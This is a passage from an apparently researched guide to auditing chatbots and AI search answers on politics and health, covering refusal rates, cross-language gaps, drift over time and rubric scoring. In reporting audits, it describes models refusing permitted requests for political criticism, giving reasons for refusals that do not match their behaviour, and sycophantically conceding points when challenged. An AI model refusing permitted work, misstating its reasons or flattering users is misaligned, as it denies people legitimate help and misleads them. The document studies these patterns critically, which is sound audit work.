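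The gap had several possible causes. Bard may have had different sources in each language. Google may have been responding to Russian law, or may have restricted political answers more tightly in Russian for its own reasons. A safety filter may have worked badly in a language that Google had tested less. A rule or a filter seems more likely than poor sources, which would more naturally have led to vague or wrong answers than to refusals. But refusal rates can't show whether anyone meant Bard to be stricter in Russian.

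An auditor can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the question | User's location, country asked about | Different sources, or rules that depend on language |
| User's location | Language, country asked about | Local law or local search results |
| Country asked about | Language, user's location | Caution or slant about particular governments |

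Comparing languages also requires a control subject. Suppose a chatbot refuses 60% of questions about one leader in Russian and 15% in English, a gap of 45 percentage points. If it refuses 40% of questions about other leaders in Russian and 10% in English, 30 of those points reflect general caution in Russian and 15 are specific to the first leader.

### Translating questions and comparing answers

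Translation can change a question's meaning. A translator might render "congestion charge" with a word that also means a fine, which invites an answer about unfairness. To catch this, auditors use back-translation, in which a second translator who hasn't seen the original turns the text back into English. If "charge" comes back as "penalty", the auditor corrects the translation. However, a stiff word-for-word translation can pass this test, so a native speaker should also check that the wording sounds natural.

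Native speakers who read the answers in the original can notice loaded words, but they know which language each answer came from, which may affect how they grade it. Translating all the answers into one language hides the original language from graders, but it may also make the loaded words more neutral.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English about political leaders, institutions and systems. They then translated each pair of answers into the same language and removed the labels. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked that answer about half the time, as guessing would produce, so the translation hadn't made answers from Chinese sound warmer in general.

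The 75.3% measures how often the answers differed in that direction, not by how much. A slight difference in tone counts as much as a disagreement about whether China is an autocracy. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example that falls between the two. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it isn't generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how one defines democracy.

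### Can the training data explain the language gap?

Waight and colleagues then looked for the cause in the text that models learn from. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web pages, for long passages shared with articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found such passages in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

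Researchers tested whether Chinese state-scripted news changes a chatbot's answers by giving the open-weight model Llama 2 13B further training on it. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. The experiment shows that state-scripted news can cause a gap between languages, but not how much of the gap in ChatGPT or Claude comes from it. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that text added late in training, as this news was, has more influence.

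Across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, the less free a country's press, the more often answers in its language favoured its government, compared with answers in English. This is only a correlation, and a company could produce the same pattern by deliberately softening its answers. But it would have had to do so in small languages such as Turkmen and Tajik as well as in larger ones, so training data is the more plausible explanation.

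The published study spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, the companies had largely retired the GPT and Claude models it tested. The researchers therefore repeated the analyses on newer models, including GPT-5.5, and the findings held. Language clearly still affects how favourable the wording is, but these results don't cover refusals, and Russia is not among the 37 countries. The high refusal rate that Noels and colleagues found for Russian-born figures came from YandexGPT, not from a Google model. None of these results shows how Gemini now answers questions about Putin in Russian.

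### Criticising restrictive governments

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, kept the language constant and varied the place it asked about. In March 2026, it tested ten models through APIs, in English and from an internet address in Australia. Five of the places actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, the researchers chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and sent seven requests about each target five times. After technical failures, they had 13,524 responses.

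Two of the requests were for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused these 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. These rates are averages, and the Board's figures for eight of the models differ widely.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
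| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board also counted as refusals any flyers or poems that were neutral or full of praise, because they didn't do what the user had asked. A user might not notice this kind of failure, so it would have been useful to report it separately.

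After adjusting for the model, place and target, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places as for the others (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because there were only ten places.

The Board says it can't determine the cause, but several of its results would be surprising if models were simply applying local law. Taiwan has no enforced law of this kind, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate among the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of these requests, compared with 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. Turkey enforces such laws, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against President Erdoğan. The models may have learned to treat some governments as sensitive subjects regardless of local law.

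Caution about the user's safety is another possible cause. The flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, so one could reasonably infer that the user was there and at risk of arrest. The Board could have tested this by adding that the protest was in Brisbane. But safety can't be the whole explanation for Taiwan, where critics of the government face no such risk.

The models' own explanations don't establish why they refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Erdoğan on the grounds that it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused a request, which shows that it associated the law with the request but not that the law caused the refusal.

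The three requests for a yes-or-no opinion produced a different pattern. Models refused 41% of them for both groups of places. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the government in permissive places, but also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive ones. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 for permissive places. An auditor who scored every "no" to protest as approval of the government would have misclassified answers that reflected concern for the protester.

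### Fifteen countries and two sets of experts

*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) examined how well chatbots cover a country's disputes when they do answer, which refusal rates don't show. The study used two topics from each of 15 countries, such as secularism in France and the healthcare system in Romania. One set of experts wrote or checked a short reference text on each topic. A second set put neutral questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok during 2025, in English and local languages. They scored the answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

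Countries' average scores for neutrality were mostly high, between 3.75 and 4.69. Scores for balance, which covered one-sidedness and "motivated omission", were weaker, averaging 3.38 for Peru and 3.50 for France and India, compared with 3.94 for Spain and 4.12 for Brazil. The local experts' notes are more informative than the scores, because in them the experts identified facts they considered central that were missing from neutral-sounding answers. Answers about French secularism often left out the laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021 that restricted religious symbols, face coverings and "separatism". Answers about Romanian healthcare described low spending and staff shortages but largely omitted a series of hospital fires and corruption scandals.

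The country scores are a poor basis for ranking countries. With eight chatbots and two topics, each country average seems to rest on only 16 whole-number scores, since all the published averages are multiples of 1/16. The gap in balance between Spain and France would then be a total of seven points across 16 scores, which a single strict grader could produce. The topics also differed from country to country, so hate crimes in Spain may be easier to describe fairly than secularism in France. Because the averages combine English and local-language answers, they don't measure the effect of language.

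### Repeating the same questions over time

To detect changes over time, an auditor asks the same systems a fixed set of questions at regular intervals. The set should include control questions whose answers should not change, such as how another city's road charge worked in the 1990s. In each round, the auditor logs the date, the model's version and settings, and whatever the product displays about itself.

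Control questions help separate the effects of news from those of model updates. Suppose mentions of the ring road rise from 20% to 45% of answers in the month that the city publishes a new traffic report, while mentions of the listed points in the control answers rise by 3 percentage points. The auditor would subtract the second change from the first and attribute the remaining 22 points to the report. This assumes that a model update would have affected both kinds of question equally. The auditor can check the assumption by asking the same questions of a model without web search, which would have no access to the report.

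Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, used both methods. They wrote 573 questions and asked each one in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front, making 12,606 prompts. The campaign could change the right answer to some questions but not to others, such as those about a candidate's upbringing. Another 32 questions covered unrelated subjects such as mathematics and medicine. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, the researchers put most of the questions to 12 systems almost every day. Eight were Claude 3 and 3.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 models without web search. The others were a Perplexity model and three of the eight with search added.

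The researchers measured how far each answer's embedding was from the average embedding of answers to the same question over the whole period. Answers from the models without search shifted abruptly around 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October shift, which affected only GPT-4o, has a known cause. OpenAI had replaced the version of GPT-4o behind the model name the researchers were using.

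The shift on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models at once. Two competing companies are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day, and two of the Claude models were dated versions, which should not change. The researchers' Perplexity queries also moved to a different model on that date, so a change to the audit's own software might be responsible. Auditors should log changes to their software as carefully as changes to the models.

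The shifts were persistent but mild. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered a question about vote shares by explaining that nobody could predict them accurately. Afterwards it apologised before giving much the same explanation. The new phrasing changes the answer's embedding without making the answer favour either candidate more.

The September data also show how control questions can mislead. Around 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed on questions that the campaign could affect but not on the stable control questions. An auditor who subtracted the change on the control questions from the change on the others would have attributed the difference to the news, but this version of the model had no access to the news. The versions with search were less useful for comparison because the researchers cut answers off at 128 tokens, often before the main point.

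### Tracking refusals and political drift

AI Watchman, the monitoring system described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tracks refusals about every two weeks. It asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. The researchers fixed the version of each page, so news can't change the input. They machine-translated the pages into Chinese for DeepSeek, and an author who reads both languages checked some of the results.

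In September 2025, average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek and OpenAI's moderation service. Changes on single topics stood out more than these averages. GPT-4.1's refusals of pages about Israel rose substantially in August, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September, when Texas legislators passed a bill on the subject. It isn't established that company policy or the news caused these changes. With 52 categories tracked, some change will often coincide with a news event by chance.

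AI Watchman's rules can also create or hide a trend. In the first round, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals gave the length of the text as the reason. From 15 August the researchers shortened such pages and tried again, so totals from before and after that date are not directly comparable. The system recognises written refusals by phrases collected in each model's first round, so refusals could seem to disappear if an update changed their wording. Because the task is to repeat a text, the system also can't detect an answer that omits one side.

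*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) measured slant. Every week for 36 weeks, the researchers put 200 questions about 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The answers stayed generally neutral but drifted to the right. The shift was small overall but larger for some topics and models. The models also hedged more over time.

The rightward shifts often coincided with new versions, which suggests that the updates caused them. Testing this requires knowing how often shifts would coincide with releases by chance. If a company released something in a third of the weeks, about a third of unrelated shifts would fall in those weeks. The hedging could also explain the shifts. If the answers began slightly left of centre, as many audits have found, replacing some opinions with hedges would move the average to the right even if no answer became more conservative.

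### How long does a result stay current?

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, measured how much consumer chatbots' answers change within a month. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, he asked Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 (at two effort settings) to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day. Two answers from the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, which was the noise floor. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 more, probably because he changed the order of the list each day. For every chatbot except Mistral's, increasing the interval from one day to 25 added only 0.06 to 0.14 to the difference.

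Changes to the services mattered more than the passage of time. On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its product, and the chatbot's average confidence fell overnight from about 4 out of 5 to about 3 and stayed there. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave far more neutral scores than usual before returning to normal, and Vasilyev could not find out why. Claude Sonnet 5 also answered differently on six days, when it gave a later training cutoff date. Of the five set-ups, only Gemini's showed no such change.

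Writers can reasonably quote an audit's figures in the present tense for up to a month after the auditor collected the last answers, provided the company hasn't announced a new version or changed the product. After that, the figures need the past tense, the model's name and the date, unless someone has repeated part of the audit. Even a month can be too long, since an auditor who finished testing Mistral's chatbot on 26 September would have had an outdated result the next day.

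The repeat audit can be much smaller than the original, but ten new answers that resemble the old ones don't show that the old figure still holds. A general pattern may last longer than any particular figure. For example, the gap between Chinese and English answers persisted in newer models, but Waight and colleagues had to repeat their tests to learn this.

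## What have audits of health answers found?

In medicine, professional bodies have often already written the reference list an auditor needs. A guideline on fever in babies, for example, names the signs that call for urgent care, and an auditor can check whether an answer mentions them. An auditor of political answers has to build the list, and one side or the other will probably object to it.

Omissions are also more dangerous in medicine than in policy debates, because a patient may act on an incomplete answer before reading anything else. *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, which tested chatbots on emergencies before Bing was renamed Copilot, classed some omissions as dangerous actions. Some answers about chest pain said to start CPR without first checking for a pulse, and some about vaginal bleeding never mentioned pregnancy.

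Some health topics divide politicians but not researchers. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, so an answer that gives both views equal space creates false balance. On other topics, medical authorities disagree about the evidence. In March 2024, England's health service stopped routinely prescribing puberty blockers to adolescents with gender dysphoria because it judged the evidence too weak. The American Academy of Pediatrics reaffirmed its support for gender-affirming care in 2023. A reference list for a question about puberty blockers should therefore include the disagreement and the reasons for it.

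Patients may weigh evidence differently even when it is clear. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns that an accurate, neutral-sounding answer can steer a patient by leaving out an alternative when the choice depends on personal values.

### Two answers on one page

Google sometimes answers a question twice on the same page, once in an AI Overview and once in a Featured Snippet, an extract from a single website. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared the two on questions about baby care and pregnancy. On 8 and 9 April 2025, they sent Google 1,508 questions from a New York address without logging in. Of these, 1,037 came from a public collection of real Bing searches. The other 471 were 157 yes-or-no questions, each worded three ways. For example, they asked whether infants can have juice, whether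 juice is safe for infants and whether it is unsafe.

An Overview appeared for 84% of the 1,508 questions and a Snippet for 32.5%. Both appeared on 322 pages, and they were inconsistent with each other on about a third of those pages (33% in the paper's summary, 32.3% in its detailed results).

Three people coded consistency by hand. They counted two answers as consistent if neither clearly contradicted the other, even if one gave more detail. They sorted the inconsistent pairs into three types.

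| Type of inconsistency | Share of the 322 pages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 1.8% | One answer calls feta unsafe in pregnancy, and the other lists it as safe |
| Mismatched numbers | 18.7% | Baby acne lasts weeks or months in one answer, and days to a couple of weeks in the other |
| Other mismatches, such as in conditions or severity | 11.8% | Only one answer says that breastfed babies should wait three to four weeks before sleeping with a pacifier |

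Direct contradictions occurred on only about six pages. Some of the mismatched numbers are milder than "inconsistent" suggests. In one published example, the Overview and the Snippet can both be true. The Overview says most babies can start cereal at around six months, and the Snippet says that by seven or eight months they can eat foods including cereal.

In the pacifier example, the Overview omitted a condition, and the coders could see this because the Snippet included it. Comparing two answers can thus reveal omissions without a reference list, but only when one answer includes what the other leaves out. The comparison also doesn't establish which answer is right.

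The overall rate depends on the mix of questions. Among those beginning with "when", 57.4% of pairs had mismatched numbers. The researchers sampled up to 100 questions of each type on each topic, so "when" questions may be more or less common in real searches than in the sample. The coders agreed reasonably well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Hu and colleagues also looked for safeguards, defined as advice to consult a health professional. They found one in 11% of Overviews and 7% of Snippets, including those that only mentioned a consultation as an option. The researchers acknowledge that no standard establishes which questions require this advice, and a parent who asks how long baby acne lasts may not need it. Explicit safeguards appeared in 13–21% of Overviews for questions about whether something was safe, depending on the wording, and in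 0–9% for the rest, depending on the type of question.

Counting safeguards also misses the warnings that matter most. By this definition, an answer that says to avoid unpasteurised cheese but doesn't mention doctors has no safeguard, while one that omits the danger but ends with "ask your doctor" has one. To measure harmful omissions, an auditor needs a list of the specific warnings for each question.

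The researchers worded each question three ways to test whether Overviews match a user's worried or hopeful tone. They found no statistically significant link between the tone of a question and the tone of its answer (*p* = 0.08). But their test treated the three versions of each question as unrelated. Comparing answers within each set would have been more sensitive, so the result is only weak evidence that wording made no difference.

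The researchers also found 157 Overviews that were in the code of the results pages but not displayed by Google. These hidden Overviews were less relevant than the visible ones, and only 31% were consistent with the Snippet on the same page, compared with 67% of visible ones. The hidden Overviews often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google therefore seems to have withheld some poor answers after generating them. An auditor who extracts text from a page's code without checking whether users can see it would report faults that no user encountered.

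### How a rubric turns an omission into a score

A rubric is a reference list with points attached. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with a rubric by physicians. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something a good answer should include, or as little as −10 if it describes something harmful. One criterion awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Another subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The score is

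score = (sum of the points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available)

Take an invented rubric for a parent who asks whether a child with a cold needs antibiotics.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics don't treat viral infections | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs that need urgent care, such as trouble breathing | +8 | No | Yes |
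| Suggests rest and fluids | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends leftover antibiotics from an earlier illness | −8 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 10/18 = 56% | 10/18 = 56% |

An answer that omits a warning can get the same score as one that gives bad advice, so an auditor has to report separately how many points were lost to missing content and how many to harmful content.

For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google from 16 to 18 September 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of them, and GPT-4.1 checked each Overview against the HealthBench rubric for that question.

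| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Points earned, all criteria | 38.2% |
| Points earned, accuracy criteria | 54.2% |
| Points earned, completeness criteria | 21.6% |
| Contained a harmful or inaccurate claim that physicians had anticipated (2,065 answers) | 22.2% |
| Referred the user to care with appropriate urgency (413 emergency questions) | 94.9% |

Most of the shortfall in both accuracy and completeness was due to omission. Accuracy criteria also award points for correct statements, and 89% of the lost accuracy points were for statements that the Overviews didn't make. The other 11% were for errors, so the 54.2% accuracy score doesn't mean that nearly half of what the Overviews stated was wrong.

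Errors were still common where physicians had anticipated them. On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the Overviews passed, but 28% of those that passed contained a specific claim that the physicians had marked as inaccurate or potentially harmful. For example, a rubric might warn against checking blood levels only every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days, a mistake that a general check can easily miss. The rate of appropriate referral was high, at 94.9%, but the remaining 5.1% represents about 21 emergency questions.

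The completeness score of 21.6% depends heavily on how much the physicians expected an answer to include. They wrote the rubrics for chatbots, whose answers tend to be longer than an Overview's average of 283 words. Some rubrics also give points for asking the patient for missing details, which suits a chatbot better than a search summary. The combined score for accuracy and completeness was almost the same for short, single-message questions (39.6%) as for all questions (39.3%), so long questions don't explain the low scores.

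Chatbots have scored much better under less demanding standards. In *Artificial intelligence in obstetrics and gynecology*, every answer from ChatGPT and Google Gemini on ten topics was rated at least "adequately complete". In *Enhancing perinatal health patient information through ChatGPT*, experts considered many of ChatGPT's answers more complete than existing guidelines. A guideline is therefore better used as a minimum standard for completeness than as an upper limit.

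The grader, GPT-4.1, is another source of uncertainty. It agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another, but that comparison used only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, which are reused across many conversations and make up 15% of the 41,180 criteria in this audit. Physicians wrote the other 85% for particular questions, and the comparison doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 graded those.

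### Citation quality and answer quality

Agnoli and colleagues also compared the pages cited in each Overview with the top five ordinary search results. The Overviews cited only 44.4% of those results. Commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline made up a larger share of the Overviews' sources than of the top results, while the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service made up a smaller share.

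A program scored every page on six yes-or-no criteria, including whether it named a qualified author, gave references and disclosed who paid for it. The Overviews' sources did worse on four of the six, but the largest gap was only 0.19 standard deviations. The researchers contrast this with Xu and colleagues' finding that Overviews cited more credible websites than Google's first page of results. The two audits' findings are more consistent than this contrast suggests, because in Xu and colleagues' data the top five results were also slightly more credible than the Overviews' sources.

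The researchers then tested whether the cited pages supported the text. A classifier rated 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported. It agreed with human coders on 76.1% of the statements they judged supported and 90.9% of those they judged unsupported. Applying the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend for LLM judges raises the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues had found support for 89.0% of claims, but their questions were mostly simpler and they used a different grader. Of all the statements in Agnoli and colleagues' sample, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

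Overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher on the physicians' rubrics (the correlation was 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, about the same as those with citations (39.2%). The researchers suggest that the model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and look for matching sources afterwards.

A simpler explanation is that the two measures test different things. A citation check tests only the statements in an answer, but most of the points were lost for leaving statements out.

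### Mental health in seven languages

In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) examined which sources people see when they ask about mental health. Between 25 June and 20 July 2026, seven annotators put 20 English questions to the free, logged-out versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. They asked each question five times as written and five times with "List your Sources." at the end. They also asked three of the questions in Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi. This produced 1,140 answers with 15,942 citations.

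The ten most cited websites received 43.6% of the English citations. Government and commercial health sites each supplied 22.6%, and academic sources 21.6%. ChatGPT contributed about 59% of the English citations, so these pooled figures reflect its answers more than those of the other products. It averaged 32 citations per English answer, against 13 for Google and 10 for Perplexity, because a few of its answers had very long lists of links. Commercial sites supplied their largest share, 33.7%, in answers about medication.

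Asking for sources made little difference to which kinds of site the products cited. The language of the question mattered more. On the three translated questions, ChatGPT averaged 17.5 citations in English and 4.3 in Twi, and a third of its Twi answers had none. Google cited nothing in 30% of its Hindi answers. The true rates of answers without citations may be higher, because annotators were instructed to repeat a question up to five times if no sources appeared.

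Many Spanish answers cited Spanish-language pages on US government sites. These may be of little use to someone in Peru, particularly someone asking for help with suicidal thoughts, as one of the translated questions did. But all the annotators were in the United States, so the audit can't show what a user in Peru would have received.

The researchers ran the same questions through the three companies' APIs on 23 July 2026, with search available. Each cell in the table gives the product's figure first and the API's second. The last two columns cover English questions only.

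| Product and API model | Answers without citations | Different websites cited | Citations to government sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, gpt-5.4-mini | 14.5%, 49.7% | 641, 21 | 26.4%, 70.6% |
| Google AI Overviews, gemini-3.5-flash | 7.1%, 9.7% | 468, 457 | 14.2%, 18.0% |
| Perplexity, Sonar | 0.3%, 0.0% | 221, 174 | 20.9%, 19.6% |

The API would have been a reasonable stand-in for the product for Perplexity, but not for ChatGPT. Anyone auditing ChatGPT through the API would have wrongly concluded that the product relies on a handful of mostly official websites and never cites commercial health sites, which supplied 22.7% of its English citations. Much of the gap arose because gpt-5.4-mini often didn't search. It ran a search for 12.1% of plain questions and 88.4% of those that asked for sources.

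The companies don't disclose which models run their free products, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves. The researchers also didn't repeat API requests that returned no sources, which makes the first column less comparable than it looks.

Nguyen and colleagues recorded sources but not the content of answers, so they couldn't tell whether an answer about suicidal thoughts left out a crisis line. Even an audit that checks for the crisis line may stop too early, since many people don't follow up on the referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) describes an audit of 17 chatbots that continues the conversation after the user declines the referral. California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services since January 2026, but the law doesn't specify what should happen after the referral.

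### Where chatbots send people who ask about abortion

A medication abortion uses two drugs, mifepristone and then misoprostol. Some anti-abortion groups promote the hormone progesterone as a way to "reverse" mifepristone. Campaign for Accountability's *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical "Abortion Pill Reversal"* (2025) cites a 2023 review which found, mostly from poor-quality data, that pregnancies were not significantly more likely to continue when women took progesterone after mifepristone than when they took mifepristone alone. Medical bodies consider the treatment unproven, so the dispute is mainly political.

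In August 2025, the group asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Grok, Perplexity, Meta AI and Google's AI Mode two questions each: whether one can reverse the effects of an abortion pill, and whether one can change one's mind after taking mifepristone. Seven of the ten answers gave the number of a helpline run by Heartbeat International, an anti-abortion organisation, and five of those gave no other number. Nine answers did not mention that many pregnancies continue after mifepristone alone. A reader who doesn't know this could easily credit progesterone for any pregnancy that survives.

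Some answers also had ranking problems. Google's answer was nearly 300 words long, but its only caution about the lack of evidence appeared near the middle, and the helpline appeared at the end.

Even if the ten answers were independent, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, and answers to the same question are likely to resemble each other. The first question also uses the word "reverse", which is common on anti-abortion websites and may have led the search tools to those sites. The group suspects that the volume of such pages explains the results, but it didn't test this, which it could have done by asking the same question in words that those websites don't use.

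The news organisation openDemocracy tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in 2026 by posing as three women in Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom. *Chatbots incitan a las mujeres a consultar fuentes de desinformación* (Dotto, 2026) describes one of them, a pregnant Italian 16-year-old. ChatGPT's answer to her combined information from clinics, activists and an anti-abortion service as though all were equally reliable. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia*, all four chatbots presented information from at least one anti-abortion organisation.

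Whether a chatbot includes an anti-abortion group in at least one answer is a weak measure, because the chance of that rises with the number of answers collected. If each answer had a 5% chance of including such a group, a chatbot that gave 40 independent answers would have an 87% chance of including one at least once. The share of answers that include such a group, and the share that identify it as anti-abortion, would be more informative.

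Groups on the other side object to the opposite referrals. Students for Life's *ChatGPT is aiding abortion vendors* (2026) criticises ChatGPT for telling users in states where abortion is illegal how to get one. MRC Free Speech America (2025) objected that chatbots recommended Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, to people who asked about crisis pregnancy centres, which try to prevent abortions. It reports that Meta AI and ChatGPT conceded the point when challenged. These concessions are poor evidence of bias, because a sycophantic model might also concede the opposite point to a challenger from the other side.

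People would still dispute an audit that used an official list of services as its reference. NPR's *Why are crisis pregnancy centers saying they can 'rule out' ectopic pregnancy?* (2026) reports that the Trump administration's website Moms.gov sends people with difficult or unexpected pregnancies to crisis pregnancy centres. An auditor who used that website as the reference list would count such a referral as correct, while many doctors would count it as a fault. A better audit would record what kind of organisation each answer names, whether the organisation provides medical care and whether the answer discloses the organisation's position on abortion. People on either side could then apply their own standard to the same data.

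Websites can also count the visitors that chatbots send them. Women on Web, which provides abortion pills by post, reports in *Artificial intelligence pathways to abortion care* that clicks from ChatGPT to its main website rose from 431 in 2024 to 8,623 in 2025. Requests for pills from those visitors rose from 38 to 1,167. These figures come from real users, whereas most audits use invented ones. But they don't include people who asked ChatGPT about abortion without seeing the link, so the increase may reflect more questions, more links or both.

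### When official guidance changes

A reference list taken from official guidance can go out of date or become disputed, as happened with US vaccine policy in 2025. In May, weeks after Hu and colleagues collected their data, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending Covid-19 vaccines for healthy pregnant women. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists continued to recommend them. In December, the CDC stopped recommending that every baby get a first dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth, and left the decision to parents and doctors if the mother had tested negative. The American Academy of Pediatrics continued to recommend the dose for all newborns.

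As with Arizona's list of candidates, an auditor should compare each answer with the guidance in force on the day it was given, and so should date every entry. HealthBench's rubrics date from May 2025 or earlier, but Agnoli and colleagues collected their Overviews in September 2026, so an Overview could have lost points for following newer guidance. This probably affected few scores because most clinical advice changes slowly, but an auditor of vaccine answers would need to revise the rubrics first.

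When authorities disagree, scoring answers against only one of them can hide the most important omission. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 100 times whether a newborn needs the hepatitis B vaccine. Forty answers give only the CDC's position, 35 give only the Academy's and 25 give both. The answers score 65% against the CDC's guidance and 60% against the Academy's, and either figure might look acceptable. But 75 answers would leave parents unaware that the two bodies disagree, so the list should include the disagreement as a separate point.

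Factual claims need a different standard from recommendations, which also depend on judgements about cost, risk and who should decide. Whether vaccines cause autism is a question of fact. In November 2025, the CDC changed its website to describe the claim that vaccines don't cause autism as not based on evidence, even though large studies had found no link. An auditor who copied the new wording into a reference list would have penalised chatbots for reporting those studies accurately. For factual claims, auditors should base the list on systematic reviews of the research. If an official body changes its position, they should update the list only if new evidence supports the change.

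Disputed recommendations are easier to score when the answer names who makes them. If an answer says "All newborns should get the vaccine at birth," an auditor can't tell whether it is outdated or deliberately follows the American Academy of Pediatrics. After the December change, "The CDC recommends the vaccine at birth for all newborns" was false, but "The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends it" was still true. An auditor can check both statements without deciding which body is right, and a parent knows whose advice to look up.
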